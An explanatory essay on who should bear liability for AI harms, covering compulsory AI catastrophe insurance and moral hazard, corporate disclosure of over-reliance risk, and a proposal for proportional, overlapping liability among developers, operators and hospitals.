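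Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such an insurer has to assess how a tool performs before setting a price, so buying the policy may reveal faults the deployer had missed.

### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance also creates moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect a company, make it pay part of each loss, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse cover. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules.

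A company that could cause more damage than it could pay for has less financial reason to prevent that damage. Suppose an AI developer has $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year but save the developer only $5 million. If the precaution costs $20 million a year, the developer has no financial reason to take it.

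Now suppose the law requires the developer to insure against the full $10 billion. An insurer that sets its premium at the expected loss would charge $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. The developer would save $50 million by spending $20 million, so it would take the precaution. But if the insurer charged the same premium either way, the developer would save nothing, not even the $5 million it would have saved without insurance. Compulsory insurance therefore encourages precautions only if the premium depends on how careful the developer is.

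Insurers often fall short of this. Trout cites critics who found that insurers charge too little to win customers, accept box-ticking as proof of safety and encourage clients to hide information. A catastrophe that has never happened is also hard to price. Trout works for an AI insurance company that could benefit from the policy he recommends, though he says it did not fund his research.

Trout recommends a narrow requirement for a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes. A specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly, would provide the cover and share what it learned about preventing losses. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because the risk would stay inside the company. He thinks this market is unlikely to appear unless governments require the insurance.

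He sees much less scope for insurers to improve safety where the harm is small or falls on a product's own customers, because customers can already punish an unsafe product by leaving. That reasoning is weaker for over-reliance, because a user who rarely sees an AI's severe failures and doesn't notice that she has stopped checking its work can't easily tell that she should leave.

### What large companies disclose about over-reliance

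Most large companies don't publicly acknowledge the risk of over-reliance on AI and unsafe use. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Only 6 of the top 100 acknowledged this risk, compared with 41 that acknowledged discrimination. An estimated 1.5% of the top 1,000 acknowledged it (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 5.5%). Among top-100 companies in sectors that experts considered extremely vulnerable to over-reliance, only 13% did.

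Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported doing something to reduce AI risks, but they rarely said which risk a measure was meant to reduce. A bank might report that it trains its staff in AI without saying whether the training teaches them to detect errors or just to use the software. The number of companies that do anything about over-reliance is therefore unknown.

The study measured disclosure, so it can't show that the silent companies are careless. A company may manage the risk well without publishing anything, or publish a statement and change nothing. The sample also left out unlisted companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

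Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. They cite evidence that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after Britain made them report them. Over-reliance is harder to measure than emissions, but a hospital could report how many planted errors its overseers caught, so that outsiders could compare it with other hospitals.

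### Overlapping liability

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, propose sharing liability among everyone who had some control. They define a liability gap as a mismatch between who is legally liable and who is morally responsible. The law may hold the wrong person liable, or nobody. Parties may escape liability by blaming one another, or by relying on whichever country's law suits them best. A victim can go uncompensated without there being a gap, since nobody need be liable for a lightning strike.

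Custers and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that avoids a passenger aircraft and crashes onto someone below. The drone did what its maker intended, and its operator could not have changed its course, so the victim may have nobody to sue. But the maker and the operator could both have planned for such emergencies, and both benefited from the flight. Custers and colleagues treat these facts as reasons to make each pay a share.

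Under this proposal, the law would presume everyone involved liable unless they could prove that they had no control at all. Those held liable would pay in proportion to their control or influence. Duties would also match what people can do, so an engineer who discovers a danger but cannot remove it would have to report it to someone who can. In the hypothetical hospital, the engineers who knew about the rare bleed would have had to tell the doctors.

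Custers and colleagues would add fiduciary duties, the strict duties of care and loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. A developer would have to put the people its system affects ahead of its own profit, which goes far beyond fixing known defects. They acknowledge that these duties, which come mainly from English-speaking legal systems, may not transfer well to countries such as Germany or Italy.

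The paper lists four drawbacks of the whole approach. Companies may resent the extra liability, and the prospect of it may discourage innovation or cooperation. Some might avoid learning about a system's dangers so that they could deny having control over it. The parties would argue over their shares of liability, and suing ten of them could cost a victim more than suing one. Nobody could fairly be held liable for some harms, because highly autonomous systems can behave in ways nobody could predict. The paper also cites the EU's proposed AI liability directive, since withdrawn, as an encouraging sign.

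This proposal comes closest to placing the duty on everyone able to prevent the harm, but the outcome depends on measuring control, which is difficult. The hospital's night doctor had some control, so she could not avoid the presumption, and a court might overestimate her share because her decision is easier to see than a choice the engineers made two years earlier. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' mistakes, so she would probably not pay the damages herself, but her reputation could still suffer.

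Proportional shares can also leave a victim with less than the court awarded. Suppose a court awards an injured patient $1 million and orders the developer to pay 60% and the hospital 40%. If the developer is bankrupt, she gets $400,000. Many legal systems let a victim collect the whole amount from any one liable party, but Custers and colleagues reject this because a party with little control could end up paying everyone's share. Britain's rule for automated cars avoids much of this difficulty by having the insurer pay first and argue about responsibility afterwards. A hospital's insurer could do the same, provided its policy didn't exclude AI.
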